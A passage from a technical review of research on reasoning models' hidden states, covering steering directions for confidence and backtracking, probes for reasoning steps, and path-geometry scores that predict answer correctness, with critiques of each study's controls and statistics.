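The commitment and confidence directions both strongly affect whether the next word is one like "But" or "Wait", but only the confidence direction has a large effect on stated confidence. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect on one output. For example, if later layers base the choice on the sum of the values along the two directions, raising either value has the same result. The commitment direction also seems more closely tied to word choice, because it stayed effective up to the last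 layers and subtracting it favoured words such as "However". The confidence direction in Olmo 3 was linked to words such as "flawless" and "questionable".

The one-way effect on stated confidence is more convincing evidence that confidence and commitment are separate than the low cosine is. The cosine could be low because Cheng and colleagues measured confidence at the end of the added rating question and commitment at the end of the proposed answer, and a model may encode the same property differently at different tokens.

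Two of their controls test simpler explanations. Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the direction might only separate late proposals from early ones. When they matched high- and low-confidence proposals by position, the difference in average position fell by 83%, but the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. They also built a direction from the probability of a backtracking word. It changed that probability more than either of the other directions but had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction does not just represent how likely the next word is to be a backtracking word.

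The effects lasted beyond one word. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence vector after the model proposed an answer mid-trace, the rest of the trace was on average 1,323 tokens shorter and restated an answer about four fewer times, with little change in accuracy. Subtracting the vector made the rest of the trace 2,511 tokens longer.

Like Ward and colleagues' direction, the confidence direction gives less clear results for reading a path. A state's position along it correlated with commitment at 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3, but not at all in the R1-trained model, even though steering worked there. Models also sometimes committed without much confidence, stopping with a remark about how long they had spent.

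### Recognising a step that goes wrong

If a direction represents an operation, it should be present whether the model performs that operation well or badly. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* for eight operations: extracting information, translating it into symbols, breaking a problem into parts, recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic and giving the final answer. GPT-5 labelled passages in traces from two Qwen models and Gemma 4 31B. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages.

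Jeong and colleagues compressed the hidden states and computed a difference-of-means direction for each operation. On new passages from Qwen3-8B, these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words and 0.718 for one given only the position in the trace. Wording therefore explains much of the probes' performance, but the hidden states add further information.

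They then applied probes trained only on correct traces to traces with wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.955 for passages with an explicit error, such as a wrong sum or an invalid inference, and 0.971 for error-free passages of the same operations in those traces. The drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, and very small for recalling a rule.

So the kind of step and its correctness are partly separate in the hidden states. In the fence-post trace, "so it needs 12 posts" is a deduction even though it is wrong, and a probe that correctly labels it as a deduction does not detect the mistake. This is not very surprising, because a wrong sum is still written like a sum. Running the words-only classifier on the same faulty passages would show how much of the 0.955 comes from wording. Jeong and colleagues also did no steering, so their directions may play no part in producing the steps.

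### The behaviours that training increases

Steering can make a behaviour more common without making the reasoning better. Reasoning training may do something similar, according to Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 language and vision-language models, then compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Three behaviours were much more common in the reasoning models:

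- Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of their traces, against 3–15% for the ordinary models.
- Hypothesis testing appeared in 22–52%, against 4–18%.
- Expressed uncertainty appeared in 25–85%, against 4–28%.

Calibrated confidence, where the model sounds as sure as its reasoning warrants, was about equally common in both.

For each behaviour, they subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from the accuracy of traces with it. Harder questions could distort this comparison by prompting more doubt and errors, so they also compared traces of the same question, using eight Qwen3-4B traces for each of 250 mathematics problems. The table gives the differences for language models in percentage points.

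| Behaviour | All traces | Same question, reasoning mode | Same question, ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training mostly increases behaviours that are only weakly related to success. This is true of expressed uncertainty and hypothesis testing, but doubtful for self-correction. In the reasoning model, self-correction is associated with a gain of 26.7 points on the same question, almost as large as the gain for calibrated confidence.

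The figures for calibrated confidence are also suspect because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces. This may have made it more likely to label a confident trace overconfident when the answer was wrong. Across all the language-model traces, accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o marked confidence as calibrated and 20.0% when it did not, so the label is nearly the same as whether the answer was right. Labelling the traces without the correct answer would give a fairer comparison, but the differences would still be correlations. A model might express calibrated confidence because its reasoning is already going well.

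### Checking what a direction represents

A probe or direction can also pick up the format of a task. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, generalizing from examples, and finding the best explanation. A probe on Qwen3-14B's states at the end of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from its own dataset, so the probe could have done equally well by recognizing the dataset.

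Sahoo and colleagues removed everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format, but the test can't show this because each kind of reasoning had its own dataset. Removing the effect of the dataset therefore also removed any difference between kinds of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent them. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was uninformative. A better test would compare different kinds of reasoning within one dataset and format. Studies that compare sentences from the same traces largely avoid this problem, though they still have to control for wording and position.

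Sahoo and colleagues also ran the random-vector control for steering, on up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong. Their chosen direction corrected 40.0% of them, and 20 random directions corrected 31.7% on average. If $k$ of $N$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

Here $k$ was 5, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. Without the random directions, the 40% might have looked like a success. The experiment used so few questions, though, that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Using 20 random directions also means the p-value can never be below 1/21, or 0.048.

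Ward and colleagues also found that random noise made their model write "wait" somewhat more often while the text stayed coherent. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than either noise or the vectors for deduction and problem set-up. Vectors for other behaviours are a stricter control than noise, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly misses the directions with the most variation. Another strict control is to shuffle the behaviour labels and recompute the difference of means.

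The test data should contain new problems, not just new traces of the training problems. Cheng and colleagues kept all the proposals from one trace in the same split, but they sampled four traces per question, so the same question could appear in both the training and the test data. Their result doesn't seem to depend on this overlap, since confidence directions from different datasets had cosines of at least 0.85 and the best ones also worked on other datasets.

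When a steering study measures a behaviour by counting words, a loss of fluency can look like success. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, more than half of all words were "wait" or "hmm" at a strength of 12. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences containing "wait" to be backtracking in unsteered text, but only 48% at that strength. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, traces under strong continuous steering usually ran to the token limit without giving an answer. Even a strength of 0.1, applied from the start, cut Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%. Steering studies should therefore report accuracy and the share of traces that reach an answer at every strength, along with the count of the behaviour.

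## Predicting from the path whether the answer will be right

Several research groups have tried to predict correctness from the path without first identifying particular behaviours. Some use fixed formulas, while others fit a classifier to labelled traces. They broadly agree on how correct and incorrect paths differ but disagree about how early in a trace the difference appears.

### Distance, wandering and alignment

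Vilas and colleagues defined three scores that need no training. Let $\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_N$ be the averages of their 500-token blocks. With steps $v_n = \bar h_n - \bar h_{n-1}$ and overall displacement $u = \bar h_N - \bar h_1$, the scores at one layer are

$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert v_n \rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \frac{v_n \cdot u}{\lVert v_n \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

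For the four-point path in the earlier worked example, net change is 7.21/4 = 1.80, cumulative change is 10 and aligned change is 0.74.

Cumulative change is the path length, and aligned change is closely related to directness. If every step has the same length $s$, the dot products sum to $\lVert u \rVert^2$, so aligned change equals $\lVert u \rVert / ((N-1)s)$, which is displacement divided by path length. The three scores therefore combine the same few quantities in different ways, and all depend on trace length.

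Vilas and colleagues tested Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Qwen3-14B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and route-finding problems with 6 to 13 points. Each model made five attempts at each problem. The table gives the AUROC, with the sign of cumulative change reversed because correct traces had lower values.

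| Model | Task | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen | Science | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| R1-trained Qwen | AIME | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| R1-trained Qwen | Routes | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Science | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Routes | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Science | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
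| Qwen3-14B | AIME | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | Routes | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The averages were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. The scores above 0.9 come from only 30 problems. The published figures may also contain copying errors, because the net and aligned change scores for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus match to three decimals on both science and AIME.

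Two measures of change across layers did worse, with average AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67. So did three measures of confidence in the first token of the answer: the gap between the two highest token scores (0.59), entropy (0.44) and perplexity (0.49). Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. Vilas and colleagues seem not to have reversed its sign, although they did so for cumulative change, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to entropy. Reversing the sign raises entropy's average from 0.44 to 0.56, still below the path scores. For Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus on science, however, it raises the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.77, above all three path scores.

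### More movement per token, less in total

Averaging over 500 tokens hides the movement from one token to the next. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, published in May 2026, measures that movement with a score called StALT:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\, \lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t-1,\ell} \rVert, \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{e^{\lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,\ell-1} \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{\lVert h_{t,k} - h_{t,k-1} \rVert}}$$

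StALT is the average speed per token, weighted toward the layers that change the state most. The exponential makes the weighting very uneven. If one layer changes the state by 40 units and another by 50, the second gets more than 99.99% of their combined weight. StALT may therefore often amount to the speed at a single layer, and that layer can differ from token to token.

The table gives AUROCs for StALT and for the plain average speed over tokens and layers. A higher score always counts as a prediction of correctness, so a value below 0.5 means that correct traces tended to score lower than incorrect ones.

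| Model | StALT, GSM8K | StALT, MATH-500 | StALT, GPQA | Speed, GSM8K | Speed, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (not a reasoning model) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
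| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

In the five reasoning models, correct traces moved faster per token, most clearly in the Qwen3 family. In the other two models, plain speed was lower for correct traces on mathematics, so fast movement is not a general sign of success. The number of tokens alone often predicted correctness about as well as StALT.

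Correct traces can move faster and still have the lower cumulative change that Vilas and colleagues found, because StALT is an average and cumulative change is a total. If correct traces move 10% further per token but contain 40% fewer tokens, their total movement is 66% as large as that of incorrect traces. StALT also measures movement between tokens, whereas Vilas and colleagues measured it between 500-token blocks.

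In an exploratory analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, the gap in speed was concentrated near the end of the response. The measurement appears to include the final answer as well as the trace, which could produce some of this pattern. A 400-token answer takes up a fifth of a 2,000-token response but only 4% of a 10,000-token one, and a response that hits the token limit may contain no answer. If the state moves differently while a model writes its answer, that difference would appear late and mostly in short, successful responses. Measuring the text before the closing delimiter separately would show whether the final answer contributes to the gap.

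### A subspace fitted to correct and incorrect traces

TRACED, the method by Jiang and colleagues, measures displacement and curvature only along eight directions fitted to labelled traces. The fitting has four steps:

1. Weight the states by their effect on the model's next-token scores, and compute the covariance of the step vectors in each trace. This matrix records how much the steps vary in each direction.
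2. Average the matrices over correct traces to get $C^+$ and over incorrect traces to get $C^-$.
3. Compute $S = C^+ - \lambda C^-$, where $\lambda$ rescales $C^-$ to the same overall size as $C^+$.
4. Keep the eight eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions where the steps of correct traces vary most relative to those of incorrect ones.

TRACED then fits one two-dimensional bell curve to the displacement and curvature of correct traces and another to those of incorrect traces. A new trace gets a high score if it fits the first curve better than the second. Jiang and colleagues generated ten traces per question and kept all ten together in either the training or the test data.

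They report that correct traces have high displacement and low curvature, which they describe as a natural separation by geometry. But choosing the directions from correctness labels can create such a separation. Suppose the steps of correct traces have a variance of 4 in each of directions A and B and 1 in each of C and D, and incorrect traces have the reverse. In the full four-dimensional space, both groups have the same typical speed, displacement and curvature. If the procedure selects two directions, it picks A and B, where correct traces take steps twice as long. After the projection, correct traces have twice the displacement and half the curvature of incorrect ones.

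The held-out results are still valid evidence that TRACED can predict correctness. They show that a classifier trained on labels works on new questions, which is a weaker claim than saying geometry alone separates correct from incorrect answers. TRACED is therefore best compared with other trained classifiers, such as a linear probe on the last token's hidden state.

| AUROC | TRACED, R1-trained Llama-8B | Linear probe, R1-trained Llama-8B | TRACED, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Linear probe, Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
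|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.777 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 0.873 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.736 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.830 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.760 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.682 |
| Fables (choosing the moral) | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.617 |

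TRACED scored higher in 11 of these 12 comparisons, but sometimes by very little. The scores were 0.7489 and 0.7471 for the R1-trained Llama model on MATH, and 0.6363 and 0.6362 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A small neural network trained on hidden states also scored higher than TRACED on TheoremQA with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by 0.791 to 0.764.

Some of the test sets also appear tiny. On MATH with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, six of the seven competing methods have AUROCs that are whole multiples of 1/64, as they would be with 8 correct and 8 incorrect traces. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.84 from such a sample is about 0.1. A lead of a few thousandths would be well within that error, although Jiang and colleagues say that their confidence intervals confirm the results are stable.

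A test without the eight directions gives better evidence for geometry. For the R1-trained Llama model, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score ranks traces, fell only from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K. Displacement and curvature therefore also carry information in the full space. On GPQA, displacement alone had an AUROC of 0.781, curvature alone had 0.724, and the two together had 0.830. These versions still used labels to fit the bell curves. A stricter test would compute one measure in the full space, fix its expected sign in advance and report its AUROC without any fitting.

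### Does displacement grow faster in correct traces?

Jiang and colleagues also plotted displacement against trace length for the R1-trained Llama model, using 16 traces per question in six subjects. Displacement grew roughly as $T^{0.82}$ in correct traces and $T^{0.53}$ in incorrect ones, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the length therefore multiplied displacement by about 1.77 in correct traces and 1.44 in incorrect ones.

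Their explanation treats the path as a steady drift plus random noise. Drift alone gives an exponent of 1, and noise alone gives the random walk's 0.5. If both are present and $p$ is the share of the squared displacement that comes from drift, the slope on a plot with logarithmic axes is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$$

The measured exponents correspond to a share of 64% for correct traces and 6% for incorrect ones. An exponent of 0.82 would therefore mean a mixture of drift and noise, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as linear growth.

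However, each point in the plot averages the final displacement of different traces with similar lengths, rather than following one path as it grows. Long correct traces may come from different questions than short ones, so the slope may not describe how any single path advances. Displacement is also measured along the directions fitted to correctness labels.

A more basic problem is that the method, as described, uses a point for every 200 tokens up to 16,000 but includes in each point all traces within 10,000 tokens of that length. The 10,000 may be a misprint for 100. If it is correct, the point at 8,000 tokens averages every trace in the analysis, and the slopes mean very little. Recording the displacement of each trace at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would be a more direct test.

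### Comparing the signs

Sun and colleagues measured distances between individual steps instead of over the whole path. These are the averages for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

| Average distance | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-to-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect paths moved equally far at the start, but correct ones moved about 6% further between the last two steps and 13% further on the way to the answer. The next table lists this result with the others.

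| Quantity | Study | Correct traces, compared with incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement divided by length | Vilas and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | Higher |
| Total movement between 500-token blocks | Vilas and colleagues | Lower |
| Alignment with the overall displacement | Vilas and colleagues | Higher |
| Average curvature | Jiang and colleagues | Lower |
| Average speed per token | *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* | Higher in reasoning models, lower in the other two on mathematics |
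| Distance from last step to answer marker | Sun and colleagues | Higher |

Most of these results suggest that correct traces tend to end further from where they start and wander less in total. The claim about wandering is well supported by the cumulative scores, which had the same sign in all nine combinations of model and task. The claim about distance needs more care because both whole-path studies divide displacement by length. For example, a displacement of 20 gives a net change of 2 over 10 blocks but only 1 over 20 blocks. Vilas and colleagues write that successful traces cover greater distances, but their score can't establish that without the undivided displacement.

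Results across subjects also differ between the studies. The StALT study found large gaps between correct and incorrect traces in mathematics and physics but much smaller ones in history and law, and links the score to multi-step reasoning. TRACED, however, reached 0.754 on questions about social situations with the R1-trained Llama model, slightly above its result on competition mathematics. Fitting to labels may explain some of the difference, since it can pick up whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in each subject.

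### Using the scores to choose an answer

A score that predicts correctness could save computation when a model makes several attempts. Vilas and colleagues generated up to five traces one after another and accepted the first whose score passed a threshold. If none did, they took a majority vote. They chose the thresholds using 30% of the problems and tested them on the rest. Compared with always generating five traces and voting, this method used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +14.1 points.

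The largest gain was for Qwen3-14B on AIME, where cumulative change raised accuracy from 70.0% to 84.1%. These percentages seem to cover different problems. The 70.0% equals 21 out of 30, the full set. The 84.1% matches 53 out of 63, which would be three test splits of 21 problems each. So part of the gain could come from which problems fell into the test splits.

The savings should also be compared with those from always taking the first answer, which uses only one attempt. On route-finding, the R1-trained model using net change accepted an answer early on 99.4% of problems, after 1.4 attempts on average. Its accuracy was 28.6%, against 27.5% for the vote. Comparing that with the accuracy of first answers would show how much the score contributed.

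In a second experiment, Vilas and colleagues ran five traces in parallel for 2,000 tokens. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then used their path scores to choose one to continue. This used 61% fewer tokens than running all five to the end, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average. On AIME, the gains were one or two problems out of 30. Continuing a randomly chosen trace would save a similar number of tokens, so the classifier has to beat random choice on accuracy.

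Other researchers train a separate network to score each answer, called a reward model. Most reward models read the text, which means processing every answer a second time. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained one with about 2 million parameters that reads the generating model's final-layer states at the ends of reasoning steps. For every correct answer with score $s_i$ and incorrect answer with score $s_j$ to the same question, training reduces

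$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the correct answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Both answers are to the same question, so the network can't reduce the loss just by recognizing easy questions.

They used it to pick one of eight answers from four Qwen3 models on four mathematics datasets. It matched or beat a text-based reward model with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. It had a smaller advantage over scores that take little compute, such as the total log-probability of the text or its length. It was more accurate than the best of these scores in 12 combinations, equally accurate in two and less accurate in two, with differences between −1.6 and +2.4 points. This comparison favours the simpler scores because it uses the best one for each combination, whereas a user would have to choose one without seeing the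 results.

The results give more evidence that the positions of the states predict correctness than that the shape of the path does. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the average AUROC within each question was 0.691 using only the last hidden state and 0.714 using the states from all steps. A version of the network that ignores the order of the steps did about as well as the standard one and scored higher for the three larger models on MATH-500. The published equations for the standard network don't include order either, so shuffling the states apparently wouldn't change its score.

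### How early the signal appears

Sun and colleagues found little difference between correct and incorrect traces until late in the solution. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart, using states from different steps of their GSM8K traces. Classifiers using the movement from Step 1 to Step 2 had an AUROC of 0.63 on average across layers. Using the states at those two steps instead gave 0.61, and adding Step 3 gave 0.63. Using the state before the answer marker and the movement into it gave an average of 0.83 and a high of 0.87, at layer 29. A classifier using only the number of steps reached 0.65.

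They conclude that both the model's final state and the way it reaches that state indicate whether the answer will be right. But the final state alone gave 0.81, and movement added only about 0.02, much like the gain from earlier steps in Li and Zhu's test. They also describe the prediction as "mid-reasoning", although the model has usually finished its calculation by the time it reaches the answer marker.

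The late signal depended strongly on the task and format. The same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU exam questions, and 0.60 on GSM8K answers written without the required step format. The subject matter was unchanged in the GSM8K test, so much of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to the layout.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, a study from July 2026, reports a much earlier signal. It used three Qwen2.5 chat models and 86 questions from MATH-500, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest, with three traces per question. It took the states from a layer three-quarters of the way through each model and reduced them to 15 principal components. A classifier used the average position, its spread, the first and last states seen so far, the average velocity, and the mean and spread of speed. It was trained and tested on different questions.

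| AUROC for correctness | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 tokens | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| First 20% of the response | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Whole response | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The 64-token result is more useful in practice, because nobody knows where the first 20% ends until the response is complete. For the smallest model, reading the rest of the response did not improve the prediction.

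Most of the classifier's inputs describe position, although the paper attributes these predictions to the geometry of the path. Of the 77 numbers, 60 give average position, spread, or the first and last states, and 15 give average velocity, which depends only on those two end states. Only the other two, the mean and spread of speed, describe the movement in between. The study's spectral measure is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of a path's variation. It predicts whether a question is easy or hard, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, rather than whether the answer is right.

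The results from Vilas and colleagues fall between those of these two studies. Their scores could reach an AUROC above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens and generally improved as the trace went on. Net change was the better early predictor on science and AIME, while cumulative change was better on route-finding. Vilas and colleagues left out aligned change because it compares every step with the end of the path, which is unknown early on.

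Li and Zhu found that including the reasoning trace can make predictions worse. They applied their reward model to Qwen3 in thinking mode on MATH-500, once with hidden states from the whole response and once with only those after the delimiter that ends the trace.

| AUROC within each question | Whole response | After the closing delimiter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.669 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.672 | 0.884 |

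They suggest that a state during deliberation may reflect a wrong hypothesis that the model later abandons. In the fence-post trace, the state after "so it needs 12 posts" could look like a failure even though the final answer is right. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The reward model takes at most 100 states and averages over them, so a long trace might be cut off, or its states might outweigh the few from the answer. The 0.884 may also rest on few questions, because only those with both correct and incorrect answers count, and Qwen3-4B solves most of MATH-500. A better test would be to prompt the model for its current answer at several points in the trace, then check whether the score follows that answer or the final one.

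The largest conflict is between Sun and colleagues, who got 0.61 to 0.63 from early steps, and the spectral study, which got 0.77 to 0.88 from the first fifth of the response. The choice of features probably doesn't explain it, since Sun and colleagues also tried the positions of the early states. The questions are a likelier reason, since GSM8K consists of fairly similar school problems, while the spectral study deliberately mixed very easy questions with very hard ones. Based on that study's reported accuracies, knowing only whether a question came from the easy or the hard group would give AUROCs of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80 for the three models. An early state that reveals the question's difficulty could therefore predict success well before the reasoning has gone right or wrong.

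## Checking whether a predictor reads the path or the question

Difficulty alone can give a predictor a high AUROC. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten easy and ten hard questions. It gets nine attempts right on every easy question and one right on every hard question. A score gives 1 to all traces of easy questions and 0 to all traces of hard ones, whatever the traces contain. Of the 100 correct traces, 90 score 1, and of the 100 incorrect traces, 90 score 0. With ties counting half,

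$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

Within any one question, all ten traces have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The overall AUROC hides this because almost all of its pairs compare traces of different questions. Of the 10,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace, only 180 compare traces of the same question, nine for each question. If the score also ranked all 180 correctly, the overall AUROC would rise only from 0.90 to 0.909. A score can also rank traces perfectly within every question but look poor overall if its typical level varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness.

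Testing on new questions keeps a predictor from memorizing which questions the model tends to get right. But new questions also differ in difficulty, so the predictor could still be using difficulty instead of the path.

### Standard probes within a single question

In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a probe's performance remains when the question is held fixed. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a logic task about the order of three objects. For each trace, they averaged the final-layer states of four tokens about 15% of the way through. They then trained a linear probe to predict from this average whether the final answer would be right.

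They tested the probe on new questions, first across all traces and then within each question:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{|P_q|\,|N_q|}\sum_{i \in P_q}\sum_{j \in N_q}\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

$Q$ is the set of questions with at least one correct and one incorrect trace, and $P_q$ and $N_q$ are the sets of correct and incorrect traces for question $q$. Every question counts equally, even if only one of its 32 traces is wrong. Ties count as 0 in the formula, so the score in the invented example would get 0 instead of 0.5. Counting ties as half would fix this.

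| AUROC, across → within questions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.51 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Average | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.52 |

The R1-trained model on GSM8K is the one exception. Its AUROC across questions was the lowest on that dataset, but it barely dropped when measured within questions. On the other two tasks, the model's within-question AUROC fell to 0.51, like the rest.

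These probes had mostly learned about the questions. The states at 15% may still contain information about the path that the probes missed, because training on mixed questions rewards a probe for detecting question difficulty first. The traces may also not have diverged much by then.

A second experiment by He and colleagues supports the same reading. They cut GSM8K traces from two of the models at successive points, added "The answer is", and sampled 128 completions. Near the start, almost none of the completions were right, but a small neural network could predict the final outcome well from the hidden states. Its AUROC then fell before rising towards the end. The researchers suggest that the influence of the question fades as the model moves away from the prompt, while information about the answer builds up later.

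### Matching positions and ranking pairs

Holding the question fixed leaves the problem of which states to compare. Step 2 may set up the problem in one trace and contain the main calculation in another. He and colleagues therefore match steps by relative position in a method called PAIR. They set the number of slots, $K$, to the most common number of steps in the training traces, and assign step $j$ of a trace with $L$ steps to slot

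$$b = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right)$$

With five slots, step 2 of a three-step trace and step 4 of a seven-step trace both go to slot 3. Each slot, or "phase", marks only a relative position in the trace, so the model may be doing different kinds of work in two steps that share a slot. The rule also needs the total number of steps, which is unknown until the trace is finished.

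For each slot, PAIR fits a linear score $s$ to pairs of states from the same question, one from a correct trace ($h^+$) and one from an incorrect trace ($h^-$). Training minimizes the loss that Li and Zhu used for their reward model, plus a small penalty on large weights. That loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and because the score is linear, anything that shifts all states of a question by the same amount cancels. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies language models that refine a whole text over several passes, gets a similar effect by centring the states within each question before fitting a direction.

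Correct and incorrect traces were generally easier to separate in later slots, so He and colleagues used the last slot to rank finished traces. They compared PAIR with four ordinary probes. The strongest of these overall reads the state just before the answer, and the table gives its result first and PAIR's second. "Best of 32" is the accuracy from using the score to choose one of the 32 traces for each question.

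| Pre-answer probe / PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | R1-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-question AUROC, GSM8K | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Within-question AUROC, MATH-500 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Within-question AUROC, logic | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| Best of 32 (%), GSM8K | 83.3 / 87.3 | 58.7 / 80.7 | 89.3 / 95.0 | 86.0 / 89.3 |
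| Best of 32 (%), MATH-500 | 46.6 / 46.6 | 83.3 / 84.7 | 68.7 / 75.3 | 84.6 / 86.7 |
| Best of 32 (%), logic | 84.0 / 92.0 | 93.3 / 97.3 | 94.6 / 96.0 | 100 / 100 |

Compared with the four probes, PAIR had the highest within-question AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations and tied for the highest in one. It had the best selection accuracy in eight combinations and tied for the best in the other four. Hidden states late in a trace therefore carry information about success that difficulty can't explain.

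The comparison is less informative about why PAIR works better. He and colleagues trained the ordinary probes on one trace per question, generated by always choosing the most likely token, but tested them on sampled traces. PAIR learned from up to 32 sampled traces per question. Three of the ordinary probes also read earlier points, such as 25% of the way through. PAIR's advantage could come from more data, better-matched data or a later position. Training an ordinary classifier on the same sampled states from the last slot would separate these from the effect of pairing.

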